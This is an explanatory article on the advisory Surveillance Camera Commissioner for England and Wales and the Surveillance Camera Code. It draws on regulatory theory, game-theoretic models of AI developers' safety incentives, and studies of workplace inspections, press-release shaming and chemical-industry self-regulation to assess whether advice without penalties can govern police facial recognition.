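# Technology commissioners with advisory codes and the oversight of AI deployment

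## What an advisory technology commissioner is

An advisory technology commissioner is a public official who oversees the use of one technology and can encourage, advise and report, but cannot give orders. The fullest example is the Surveillance Camera Commissioner for England and Wales (the Commissioner). Parliament created the post in 2012 with closed-circuit television (CCTV) in mind, and its work has since spread to police facial recognition. Since 2021, one person has held it together with the post of Biometrics Commissioner, which covers police use of DNA and fingerprints. The government now plans to replace the office with a body that can enforce standards.

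The Commissioner's main instrument is the Surveillance Camera Code, issued by the Home Secretary, the minister responsible for policing. It is an advisory code, meaning a published set of rules whose breach carries no penalty in itself.

### Why Parliament created the post

Nobody knew how many surveillance cameras Britain had by 2010. In a House of Lords debate in December 2011, the opposition peer Lord Rosser contrasted the commonly quoted figure of 4.2 million with a police chiefs' estimate of 1.8 million (Hansard, 2011). Police forces also used automatic number plate recognition (ANPR), in which cameras read number plates and software checks them against databases of wanted vehicles. Police systems were taking 10 to 14 million readings a day, according to the Home Office's *Consultation on a Code of Practice Relating to Surveillance Cameras* (2011). Data protection law governed the handling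 of the images and a separate statute governed covert surveillance, but no single framework covered cameras used openly.

Project Champion in Birmingham then followed, with 169 automatic number plate recognition (ANPR) cameras and 49 CCTV cameras, according to Local Government Lawyer. Most were in Sparkbrook and Washwood Heath, two areas with large Muslim populations. A series of complaints halted the project in June 2010, and ministers cited the episode in both Houses as a reason for a code. James Brokenshire, the Home Office minister in the Commons, argued that "people's trust and confidence" in the cameras around them mattered, rather than the number of cameras (Parallel Parliament, *Protection of Freedoms Bill Debate*, 2011).

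The coalition government had promised both to regulate CCTV further and to keep regulation down, and the design of the post reflects both promises. In the impact assessment for its consultation, the Home Office listed minimising cost, bureaucracy and regulation among its main considerations. It expected the scheme to be cost neutral, partly because an interim CCTV regulator was already in place and partly because it assumed that police and councils already did most of what a code would recommend. Officials entered "Self regulation" as the organisation that would enforce the policy. More than a year before the bill became law, they also acknowledged the risk that the lack of enforcement powers and penalties might limit the code's effect.

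### Sections 29 to 35 of the Act

Section 29 of the *Protection of Freedoms Act 2012* requires the Home Secretary to prepare a code of practice on surveillance camera systems, after consulting police chiefs, the Information Commissioner (the data protection regulator), the Surveillance Camera Commissioner and others. The Act's definition of these systems includes CCTV, ANPR and any system for "storing, receiving, transmitting, processing or checking" their images, so it covers software as well as cameras.

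Under sections 30 to 32, both Houses of Parliament had to approve the first code, which took effect in August 2013. A revised code needs no such vote, but either House can block it within 40 days. The current version went before Parliament on 16 November 2021 and took effect on 12 January 2022, according to the Home Office's *Update to surveillance camera code*. The Commissioner promotes a code written by the minister whose department is also responsible for policing.

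Section 33 requires each "relevant authority" to have regard to the code. These authorities include local councils, police and crime commissioners and chief constables, and the Home Secretary can add others by order if both Houses agree. *Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 (Code of Practice for Surveillance Camera Systems)* (2013), the order that brought the first code into force, added three specialist police forces and the Serious Organised Crime Agency. Shops, shopping centres and hospitals are outside the duty, although they may adopt the code voluntarily. Lord Rosser told the Lords that, on an estimate by councils and police chiefs, the duty would cover just 3 per cent of cameras. When Lord Phillips of Sudbury asked why a shopping centre should be exempt, Baroness Stowell answered that the government preferred to start with councils and police, whose example would influence other operators,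 and to extend the duty later if necessary (Parallel Parliament, *Protection of Freedoms Bill Debate*, 2011).

In the Home Office's current *Surveillance Camera Code of Practice* (2021), to "have regard" to the guidance means that an authority must take it into account but may depart from it if it has, and gives, clear reasons.

Failing to follow the code does not by itself expose anyone to criminal or civil proceedings. But the code is admissible as evidence in such proceedings, and a court may take into account an authority's failure to have regard to it. For example, someone suing a police force for breach of privacy can cite the force's disregard of the code, but cannot sue over that alone. *Grim RIPA*, a Solicitors Journal article on the bill, noted that claimants could also enforce the code through judicial review, in which the High Court examines whether a public body acted lawfully.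 In the Lords, Lord Tunnicliffe called the court provision "the only real enforcement tool", but worried that it might prove too strong, with defence lawyers using small breaches to get camera evidence thrown out. The minister, Lord Henley, thought that unlikely.

### Three functions and four missing powers

Section 34 gives the Commissioner three functions: to encourage compliance with the code, to review how it operates, and to advise on it, including on changes and breaches. Section 35 requires the Commissioner to report on this work every year. The Home Secretary must lay the report before Parliament and the Commissioner must publish it, so a minister cannot lawfully withhold an unwelcome report. The section does not require the government to reply.

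The Home Secretary appoints the Commissioner, sets the terms of the appointment and decides how many staff the office needs. Baroness Hamwee proposed that the Crown should make the appointment, as it does for the Information Commissioner. Lord Henley refused, saying that the Information Commissioner has a wider remit and regulates the government itself. But he promised that the Commissioner would act "without fear or favour", as Parallel Parliament's *Protection of Freedoms Bill Debate* (2011) records.

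The Act leaves out most of what people associate with a regulator:

- **Inspection.** The Commissioner cannot enter a control room or examine a system without the operator's consent.
- **Compulsory information.** The Commissioner can send a council a questionnaire, but has no power to make it answer.
- **Orders.** The Commissioner cannot tell a police force to switch off a camera, change a procedure or stop a trial.
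- **Fines.** The Commissioner cannot penalise anyone, however serious the breach.

The lack of enforcement powers was deliberate. The Home Office wrote in 2011 that the role was "not one of enforcement", and the Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *About us* page stated that the office had "no enforcement or inspection powers". The Commissioner also has no statutory role in resolving complaints from the public. The Commissioner can only persuade, using expertise, access to ministers and the ability to criticise in public.

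### What the code asks for

The code consists of twelve principles with a few paragraphs of guidance under each. In brief, an operator should:

1. use cameras only for a stated, legitimate purpose that meets a pressing need;
2. weigh the effect on privacy, and keep reviewing it;
3. be as open as possible, with a contact point for complaints;
4. make clear who is responsible for the system;
5. write the rules before switching the system on, and train staff in them;
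6. keep no more footage than the purpose requires, and then delete it;
7. restrict who can see the footage and who can receive copies;
8. work to recognised technical and professional standards;
9. keep the images secure;
10. review and audit the system regularly, and publish reports;
11. get images good enough to serve as evidence;
12. keep any database used for matching accurate and up to date.

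For example, the first principle would apply to a council that wants a camera outside a row of late-night bars. Preventing crime and disorder counts as a legitimate aim, but the council would also have to show a pressing need, which is harder. It would want police records of assaults on that street. An unspent grant for cameras would not show a need, since under the guidance available funding should not determine the design. The council then has to turn the purpose into objectives that it can check later, such as fewer assaults or more usable footage for investigators. The police will probably use the images, so the council should find out what they need, such as a camera that can pick out a face at night. If the council decides two years later to use the camera to catch drivers in a bus lane as well, it should consult before extending the purpose.

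A council that skips that consultation without good reason has failed in its duty to have regard to the code. The Commissioner can write to the council, offer advice and name it in the annual report. A resident who objects can use the council's complaints procedure, go to the Information Commissioner if the problem concerns personal data, or seek a judicial review if they can pay for one.

Parts of the code restate binding law. For instance, data protection law, which the Information Commissioner enforces, already requires operators to tell people that a camera is filming them. An operator who ignores that part of the code may well face a penalty, but under data protection law rather than the code.

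### How facial recognition changed the job

Facial recognition software finds a face in an image and converts its features into a string of numbers called a template. It then calculates a score for how similar that template is to others. The score doesn't establish that two pictures show the same person, so somebody has to choose the threshold above which the system reports a possible match. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but also makes the system miss more of the people the police are looking for.

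Live facial recognition software compares the face of everyone who walks past a camera with a watchlist of images of people the police want to find. It alerts an officer when a similarity score crosses the threshold, and the officer decides whether to stop the person. Under the code, police should immediately or almost immediately delete the biometric data of everyone who doesn't trigger an alert.

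Even a small error rate matters at this scale. If 20,000 people pass the camera and two of them are on the watchlist, software that spots both but also raises a false alert for one passer-by in 5,000 will produce two true alerts and about four false ones. Two-thirds of the people it flags are not on the watchlist, even though it judged nearly every face correctly.

Investigators use retrospective facial recognition after an event to help identify an unknown person. They compare a picture of the person, perhaps from a shop's CCTV or a witness's phone, with a large store of images such as police custody photographs. The software returns the most likely candidates for them to check. Unlike live recognition, which scans a whole crowd, the search starts from one person with some link to an incident, but it may cover millions of stored faces.

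Both uses came within the Commissioner's remit because comparing a face with a database is a way of "checking" an image under the wide definition in section 29. Parliament did not vote separately on whether a camera commissioner should oversee artificial intelligence. In its 2011 consultation, the Home Office had described facial recognition as about to become an established part of CCTV. But the *Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 Explanatory Notes* (2012) make clear that the code did not have to give guidance on emerging technologies not yet in wide use. By October 2020 the Commissioner was about to publish updated guidance for police on live facial recognition, according to his *Survey of Local Authorities Compliance with the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012* (2020).

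An overseer can learn a good deal about an ordinary camera from where it points, what is written on the sign beneath it and how long the operator keeps the footage. With facial recognition, the important facts are the software's error rates, whether those rates differ between ethnic groups, where the match threshold is set and who is on the watchlist. The current code, which ministers revised after the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in the Bridges case, touches on all of these except the threshold. It calls for suitable validation, a check for unacceptable bias and human involvement before any decision that harms someone. For live use, chief constables should also publish the categories of people on their watchlists and their criteria for deployment. The code has no equivalent provisions for retrospective searches, which fall under its general principles. Police forces and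 their suppliers hold most of the information an overseer needs, and the Commissioner cannot compel them to disclose it.

William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, predicted in the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) that video analytics (software that interprets footage) would "radically evolve" what ordinary cameras can do. He also called for oversight with powers of audit, inspection and compliance.

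### How much legal force a code can have

Codes of practice differ in what they require and in the consequences of ignoring them. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Form | What the organisation must do | If it departs from the code | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary promise | Nothing, in law | Criticism and loss of trust | A shopping centre that adopts the Surveillance Camera Code |
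| Duty to have regard | Consider the code and have clear reasons for departing from it | A court may take the failure into account | A council or police force under the same code |
| Comply or explain | Follow each rule or publish the reason for not doing so | Silence is itself a breach | A listed company under the UK Corporate Governance Code |
| Duty to comply, backed by orders | Follow the rules | A regulator can order changes or impose a fine | An organisation handling personal data under data protection law |

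For councils and police forces, the Surveillance Camera Code is on the second row. It comes close to "comply or explain" because an authority must be able to give its reasons for departing from the code. But the Act does not require the authority to publish those reasons, so a departure may go unnoticed until someone asks or sues. For nearly everyone else, the code is a voluntary promise. The exception is a private firm that runs cameras for a council. The firm has no statutory duty to follow the code, but under the code, the council should make this a duty in the contract.

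The code is advisory in the sense that matters to a police force deciding whether to change its plans. The force has a binding duty to consider the code, but the code's content is not binding. Lord Henley's two descriptions of it in the same debate, as "binding on the relevant authorities" and as a document that "does not impose absolute requirements", can therefore both be defended. The code's authority is easy to overrate because it is statutory, in that an Act requires it to exist and Parliament approved it, and because several of its principles use the word "must".

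In 2011 the Home Office promised to consider further regulation if progress was insufficient, either by widening the list of relevant authorities or by making parts of the code mandatory. Its *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) proposed an oversight body with powers to "monitor compliance and enforce standards".

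## What regulatory theory predicts for a code without penalties

Replacing an advisory commissioner with an enforcement body makes sense only if advice alone changes too little. Much of regulatory theory suggests that it does, but it also gives good reasons to start with advice.

### The case for an advisory code

A government that regulates a new technology early has to guess at its effects. If it waits until the effects are clear, people may depend on the technology so heavily that changing it is slow and expensive. This is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

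An advisory code eases the first half of the dilemma. Ministers can issue one with incomplete knowledge, because a mistaken rule does less damage when authorities may depart from it for good reason. The code does little for the second half, because an adviser without powers is badly placed to change a technology that police forces have already bought and built into their work.

AI develops faster than traditional regulation can follow, which Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls the "pacing problem" in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. He adds that some of AI's risks, such as biased algorithms, fall outside every existing agency's remit. One response is "soft law", which Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* defines as a programme that creates substantial expectations "not directly enforceable by the government". In *Why Soft Law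 is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Marchant adapts Churchill's remark about democracy, writing that soft law may be the worst form of governance except for all the others.

The Surveillance Camera Code has this flexibility on paper, since ministers can revise it without a vote in Parliament, but someone still has to decide to revise it. The argument from speed is about who writes the rules and how detailed they are. It doesn't count against penalties, because ministers could revise the code just as quickly if a regulator enforced it.

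The argument from candour is that regulators learn more when they don't start with penalties. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) drew on Braithwaite's fieldwork with nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies. Inspectors who arrived as tough law enforcers learned little, while friendly ones got tip-offs from staff. Punishment as a first resort also insulted conscientious managers and encouraged firms to hunt for loopholes. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that regulators had to rely heavily on persuasion where technology changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up.

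But they did not conclude that a regulator should rely on persuasion alone. Staff who informed on their employers did so partly because they thought it was right and partly because they feared being punished themselves. If an agency never punishes anyone, staff have only the first reason to inform.

### When compliance pays

The deterrence model treats an organisation as a calculator of costs. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, analysed law enforcement as a choice about how likely offenders are to be caught and how severely to punish them. Adding reputation gives a simple rule. An organisation adopts a safeguard when

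C < p × (F + R)

where C is the cost of the safeguard, p is the chance that outsiders discover its absence, F is the penalty and R is the damage to the organisation's reputation.

A hypothetical police force is about to use facial recognition. It should first test whether the software makes more errors with some ethnic groups than with others, which would cost £60,000, including the delay. If the force skips the test, there is a 10 per cent chance that someone finds out, and the resulting criticism and loss of public cooperation would be as bad for the force as losing £200,000. A regulator with binding power could also suspend the system, which would be as bad for the force as losing £600,000.

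| Invented case | Chance of exposure | Loss if exposed | Expected loss | Does the £60,000 test pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10% | £200,000 | £20,000 | No |
| Regulator always suspends use | 10% | £800,000 | £80,000 | Yes |
| Regulator suspends use half the time | 10% | £500,000 on average | £50,000 | No |
| No penalty, but frequent inspection | 40% | £200,000 | £80,000 | Yes |

Reputation alone is enough when R is greater than C divided by p. Here, the damage would have to exceed £600,000, or the chance of exposure would have to exceed 30 per cent. Much less damage, or a much lower chance of exposure, would justify a cheap safeguard. If the force could put up proper signs for £5,000, an expected loss of £20,000 would be ample reason to do so.

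The third row shows that a power the regulator seldom uses may change nothing. The fourth row shows that inspection can substitute for penalties if the organisation cares about its reputation. Without either power, the Commissioner has to rely mainly on raising R, by making criticism more damaging to the organisation.

A suspension also costs the force more as the technology becomes more valuable, whereas criticism may not. Suppose the force comes to rely on facial recognition so much that a delay for testing costs ten times as much, and so does a suspension. The test now costs £600,000. If the reputational damage stays at £200,000, the expected loss without a penalty is still £20,000. With certain suspension it rises to £620,000, just enough to make the test worthwhile.

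Real organisations are less calculating than this. Braithwaite saw profit-making nursing homes agree to expensive improvements in places where the authorities never prosecuted. Managers said they agreed because it was the law or because the residents needed the improvements. Ayres and Braithwaite also cite Chester Bowles, a wartime official at the US Office of Price Administration, who concluded that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule unconditionally, 5 per cent would try to evade it, and the other 75 per cent would probably obey, but only if the threat to the dishonest 5 per cent was credible. These figures are one administrator's judgement about price controls and shouldn't be applied to police forces. But they suggest why compliance with a regulator without penalties might start high and then fall, as the willing majority notices that evasion goes unpunished.

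### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite proposed that regulators arrange their powers as a pyramid. In their example, the regulator mostly uses persuasion, which forms the base. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes. After that it can suspend the firm's licence and finally revoke it. The regulator moves up a layer when a firm refuses to cooperate and comes back down when the firm reforms.

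A regulator that can only close a business will rarely dare to do so, and the business knows it. Smaller sanctions let the regulator respond to each refusal in proportion, which makes its next threat believable.

According to Ayres and Braithwaite, persuasion at the base of the enforcement pyramid works because of the sanctions above it, and firms would be less willing to regulate themselves if the regulator lost its toughest sanctions. A manager who expects the regulator's next step to be harsher has a reason to settle now. Sanctions also let managers who would have complied anyway tell their colleagues that rivals won't gain by cheating.

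Their evidence for this claim is only suggestive. A survey of 96 Australian regulators had identified a group with enormous powers, such as closing a broadcaster or halting an oil rig, that almost never used them and relied on quiet persuasion. But the survey could not measure whether these agencies achieved more than the others.

Some regulators manage by bluffing. Ayres and Braithwaite describe research on British water pollution inspectors who had only trivial fines to back them and played up the humiliation of appearing in court. The Commissioner could hardly do this after openly disclaiming any power to enforce.

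The upper layers exist in the Commissioner's field, but they belong to the Information Commissioner, the courts and ministers, who can propose new legislation. The Home Office mildly threatened legislation in 2011, when it promised to consider further regulation.

Environmental economists have studied how the threat of regulation affects voluntary agreements. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a regulator that negotiates with a polluter under the threat of legislation. In their model, a regulator and a single polluter always have a deal available that suits both, but how much pollution it prevents depends on how likely legislation is. With many firms, some can leave the effort to others. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that some firms would still have reason to take part when the threat was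 a tax on the whole industry.

*Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) models polluters who lobby the legislature that would otherwise set a binding quota. In the model, a voluntary agreement never reaches the best outcome for society, but it can get closer than the quota would. This advantage depends on a real prospect of legislation, and a promise to "consider" regulating with no date attached offers only a weak one.

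### Models of AI developers that restrain themselves

Several researchers have asked when AI developers would act safely without a regulator forcing them to. Their models differ in what replaces the regulator's penalty.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines a sanction that developers agree to in advance. In its model, two teams race for a large prize. A team can take safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skip them and move s times as fast. If it skips them, a disaster wipes out its gains with probability d. The paper uses evolutionary game theory, which follows a population of players who tend to copy whichever strategy is earning more.

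If skipping precautions makes a team s times as fast and carries a disaster risk of d, two reckless teams together earn about s(1 − d) times as much as two careful ones when the prize is large. Recklessness benefits the pair as long as this figure is above 1. But a reckless team also beats a careful rival to the whole prize, so recklessness keeps spreading until 3s(1 − d) falls below 1. If s is 1.5, the thresholds are disaster risks of about 33 and 78 per cent. Between those two levels of risk, both teams would do better with precautions but tend to skip them.

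Punishing all recklessness can help in this middle range, but below 33 per cent it also suppresses risks worth taking. Han and colleagues then let teams choose whether to sign a mutual safety agreement, and punished only those that signed and broke it. Safety improved in the middle range, while teams in low-risk races remained free to take risks. The results were similar whether the other team or an outside institution punished them. When punishing reduced the punisher's payoff as much as the offender's, some teams signed the agreement and then broke it.

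This is the clearest case in which a voluntary regime does better than a mandatory one, but it assumes that the mandatory regime must punish without knowing whether a race is low-risk or dangerous, and that a disaster harms only the team that took the risk. When facial recognition leads to a wrongful arrest, someone other than the deployer bears much of the harm. The Surveillance Camera Code is also nearly the reverse of the voluntary regime that worked. Han's teams were free to opt out, but were punished if they made a commitment and broke it. Police forces and councils cannot opt out of the duty to have regard to the code, but they face no penalty for departing from its content.

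An advisory commissioner has more in common with the press in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), where bad publicity is the only sanction. Developers make safe or unsafe products, and users can adopt everything, adopt nothing, or follow one of two news sources. One source investigates and is usually right but costs something to follow, while the other is free and no more accurate than a coin toss.

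From the payoffs in the model, a safe product is the better choice for a developer when its extra cost is below

(2q − 1) × b × m

where q is the accuracy of the good source, b is what the developer gains from each adoption, and m is the share of users who follow that source. In one of the standard settings the source is right 90 per cent of the time, an adoption is worth 0.4 and safety costs 0.1. At least 31 per cent of users then have to follow accurate reporting, or unsafe products pay better.

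Publicity often worked in the simulations, but it was fragile. Of about 1.2 million starting points, 38.6 per cent led to every developer being unsafe and every user refusing to adopt. In other cases, behaviour cycled. Once most products were safe, users stopped paying attention to the news, and unsafe developers moved in until attention became worthwhile again. But simulations with small populations and some random experimentation regularly escaped from the all-unsafe state.

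In this model, bad publicity hurts because users can refuse the product, but someone walking past a police camera cannot refuse it. Councillors, voters and local newspapers may pressure the force, but the link between a critical report and a loss to the operator is weaker than Correia da Fonseca and colleagues assumed.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that face no outside sanction. Each chooses how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at its own steady pace. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is moderate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. When it is high, holding back is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by abandoning it, and racing regardless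 of circumstances is no longer an equilibrium.

Secrecy makes restraint harder because, at moderate risk, two firms that are holding back will keep doing so only if each can see the other's internal progress soon enough to respond. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could help firms see that progress sooner. A legal power to compel information might do the same, even without a power to fine.

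Binding rules can also fail if they are weak or aimed at the wrong party. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) modelled a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it. A low safety standard that binds only the specialist can make the final product less safe than no regulation, because the developer invests less in safety when it knows the specialist must make up the difference. Suitable standards for both can raise safety and leave both better off. The Surveillance Camera Code likewise places its duty on the forces and councils that use the software rather than on the companies that make it. An enforcement body that held only those users to a low standard could create the same problem.

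None of these models measures how much bad publicity harms a real organisation. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the effect of public scandals on developers' incentives as an open question. Field trials of inspection and publicity can provide some of the missing data.

### Predictions for the Surveillance Camera Code

If the deterrence model is broadly right, organisations should comply less with principles that take more effort to follow. Councils and police forces should put up signs and name a contact point more readily than they test software for bias or reconsider whether they need a camera. Large, closely watched organisations should comply more than obscure ones, and few private operators should adopt the code voluntarily. If organisations complied equally well with easy and demanding principles, that would count against the model and would suggest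 that professional pride or respect for the law matters more.

Theory predicts that the Commissioner will hear least about problems that only the operator can see. Passers-by can notice a missing sign, but they can't see a badly chosen match threshold or a watchlist full of people who should not be on it. Organisations with poor systems have the most reason to ignore a questionnaire or rate themselves generously, so self-assessments should look better than independent audits of the same systems. Penalties would not necessarily fix this, since fear of punishment can also make people hide problems. Compulsory access to records would help more directly.

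As facial recognition becomes more useful to the police, advice should lose influence over the most important decisions. Forces might accept suggestions about signs and paperwork but resist any that would delay or stop a deployment. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model become more cautious as the danger grows, but only because the disaster would ruin them too. A police force that stops the wrong person does not face ruin, so there is less reason to expect rising risk to make it more cautious.

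Compliance should also depend on the threat of stronger measures, improving when a court case or a bill looks likely and slipping when ministers lose interest. If it stayed high through long periods without any such threat, the Commissioner's persuasion would explain more of it than Ayres and Braithwaite's theory allows.

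## Experiments and statistical studies on inspection, publicity and self-regulation

No government has assigned binding powers at random to some technology regulators and not others, so nobody can directly measure what the Commissioner loses by lacking them. The nearest good evidence comes from workplace safety and pollution control in the United States. Researchers there could compare recorded injuries or emissions across thousands of similar sites, and a few administrative quirks worked almost like experiments.

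### Random inspections

Safety inspectors often visit a workplace because someone has complained or died there. Comparing inspected sites with uninspected ones can therefore make inspection look useless, because the inspected sites were more dangerous to begin with. California's safety regulator avoided this problem by picking some of its visits at random within high-injury industries. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the regulator could have picked but didn't. Injuries fell by about 9 per cent after an inspection, and the cost of compensation claims fell by 26 per cent. The researchers found no damage to sales, employment or credit ratings.

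The regulator chose firms to inspect at random, but the researchers never had the full list from which it drew, so they had to build their comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and other traits. In a review with the same title, the US Department of Labor therefore classed the study as nonexperimental and rated its causal evidence "moderate". Injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, which makes a large hidden difference between them less likely.

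The same three researchers later studied inspections that were assigned at random. Each year the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) listed the workplaces with the highest injury rates, and where a local office could not visit them all, software chose at random which to inspect. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, by the philanthropic funder Arnold Ventures, describes the results for 13,251 workplaces. The chosen workplaces had 3 per cent fewer injuries involving days off work than the others over the inspection year and the next three. Inspectors reached only about 80 per cent of the chosen workplaces, so the effect of an actual visit was nearer 4 per cent, or 0.8 injuries. At $3,400 a visit, each injury avoided cost about $4,250. But the result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, since chance alone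 would produce a difference this large about 7 per cent of the time if inspections had no effect.

The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), gives a larger estimate of 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, a 9 per cent reduction. Part of the gap probably arises because inspectors visited 24 per cent of the comparison workplaces within three years anyway, and the 4 per cent figure does not adjust for that.

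Li and Singleton (2019), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, found a shorter-lived benefit. They studied the same federal programme, but compared workplaces just above the injury rate that triggered an inspection with others just below it. Their 2017 working paper estimated that an inspection prevented about 1.6 cases per 100 full-time workers, counting injuries that led to time off, lighter duties or a transfer. The published paper shows this improvement only in the following calendar year, with no effect in later years or on other kinds of case. Inspections probably prevent injuries, but estimates of how many, and for how long, differ a good deal.

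All of these inspections came with the threat of punishment. When an OSHA inspector finds a violation, the agency normally issues a citation and usually a fine, which it often reduces if the employer fixes the problem at once, as Johnson and colleagues explain in their online appendix. The studies therefore measure the combined effect of the visit and the penalty. An advisory commissioner who gained only a right of entry might achieve less.

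How thoroughly inspectors investigate also seems to matter. John Mendeloff and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, studied a California rule that made employers adopt a written injury prevention programme. Medical Xpress (2012) reported that they found only a small effect on safety, which Mendeloff blamed mainly on inspectors reading the document and going no further. When inspectors investigated and found that an employer had failed to train workers, deal with hazards or look into the causes of injuries, average injury rates fell by more than 20 per cent over the next two years. Some of that fall may have been a return to normal after an unusually bad year. Inspectors cited employers for such failures in only about 5 per cent of inspections. The study suggests that checking a camera system's paperwork may not be enough, because a police force with an impeccable watchlist policy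 can still load the wrong faces.

### Publicity as a sanction

A public report is the Commissioner's strongest tool, so the most relevant study is of press releases. OSHA had long told newspapers about some of its worst cases. In April 2009, for example, it fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275 and issued a release that listed hazards such as missing guardrails and flexible cords in place of fixed wiring. The local paper ran the story the same day. In May 2009, headquarters told every regional office to issue a release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region.

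Johnson (2020) used this cutoff as an experiment in *Regulation by Shaming*. OSHA issued a press release about an employer with a $41,000 penalty but usually not about one with a $39,000 penalty, although their safety records were probably much alike. OSHA did not disclose the cutoff, so employers had little chance to bargain their penalties down to just below it. Johnson then looked at what happened at other workplaces nearby, using a sample of 150,000 inspections, according to Benevit's *What are the impacts of disclosing workplace safety violations by companies?*

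In the working version of the paper, Johnson (2017) estimated that one press release led to 73 per cent fewer violations at workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. He cites an earlier estimate that an inspection reduces later violations at the inspected site by only 28 to 48 per cent. Serious accidents at neighbouring workplaces also became rarer, so employers were doing more than preparing for inspections.

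The published estimate is that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The working version gave a figure of 40 or more, described as conservative. Both figures imply that a press release improves compliance far more than a single inspection does, but it would be unwise to rely on either number, since the conversion presumably depends on how many neighbours share the benefit and how much a typical inspection achieves.

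Employers may have reacted because they feared their workers' anger, or because the news reminded them that OSHA existed and imposed fines. Johnson found evidence for the first explanation. Compliance improved substantially where unions were strong, whether or not the workplace itself had a union, and did not improve where they were weak. Publicity therefore needs an audience that can put pressure on the organisation, and an American Economic Association article on the research noted that declining unions and struggling local newspapers might make the policy less effective.

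OSHA inspectors had visited the workplaces on both sides of the cutoff, recorded violations and proposed penalties of nearly the same size. Johnson's comparison therefore measures what publicity adds to a verified finding and a proposed penalty of about $40,000. It cannot show the effect of publicity alone, which is what the Commissioner has to rely on.

One study of environmental inspections suggests that the fine matters. Shimshack and Ward (2005), as summarised by Johnson, found that an inspection ending in a fine substantially reduced violations across the whole state, while an inspection without one had no detectable effect. Perhaps managers elsewhere responded to the fines. But an inspector who imposes no fine may also have found nothing wrong, which would give other managers no reason to worry.

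The Commissioner can criticise only what an organisation discloses or somebody else uncovers. A force that answers questions frankly therefore gives the Commissioner more to criticise than one that keeps quiet. OSHA's press releases did not reward silence in this way, because its inspectors had seen violations, such as missing guardrails, first-hand.

OSHA published soon after each case, described the faults in detail and sent the story to local newspapers and the trade press, where similar employers would see it. A commissioner could do these things without any new law whenever the facts are already public or the organisation admits them. Nobody has tested whether this would work nearly as well without a penalty in the headline.

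### Promises of self-regulation

The American chemical industry ran the longest well-measured trial of a code without penalties. In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of more than 100 management practices that all members had to adopt. Each company rated its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The Commissioner's self-assessment tool, a questionnaire that organisations use to rate their own camera systems against the code, also depends on honest answers.

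The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme, but it never did so in its first decade. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The practices also let companies set their own targets, so a firm could meet a promise to reduce waste by redesigning a production line or by using less paper in its offices.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other firms. They used federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions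 were above or below that figure.

Firms that were dirtier than others in their sector were more likely to join, and King and Lenox found no evidence that joining made them improve faster than non-members. In the simpler analysis, members improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after allowing for fixed differences between firms, so it would be too strong to say that the code made members worse.

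Weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, but the decline sped up mainly among firms outside Responsible Care. After 1990, the annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about 2 points among members. An association could still easily have presented the industry-wide fall as a success for its code. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped indirectly, by drawing public attention to firms that had not joined. They also allow that members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier at the start, or may already have made the easy improvements.

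They argue that the programme failed because it worked as a "smoke screen". Before it existed, outsiders could learn something from how each company responded to public pressure. Afterwards, careful and careless companies displayed the same badge, and a careless one could point to its membership if something went wrong. The Surveillance Camera Code carries the same risk if a council can cite a flattering self-assessment that no outsider has checked.

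King and Lenox contrast this with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear industry's own safety body, which one scholar credits with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice passed its private assessments to the government's nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Nuclear operators were also fewer and competed less, so penalties may not be the whole explanation. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people independent of the industry who can find out what its members are doing.

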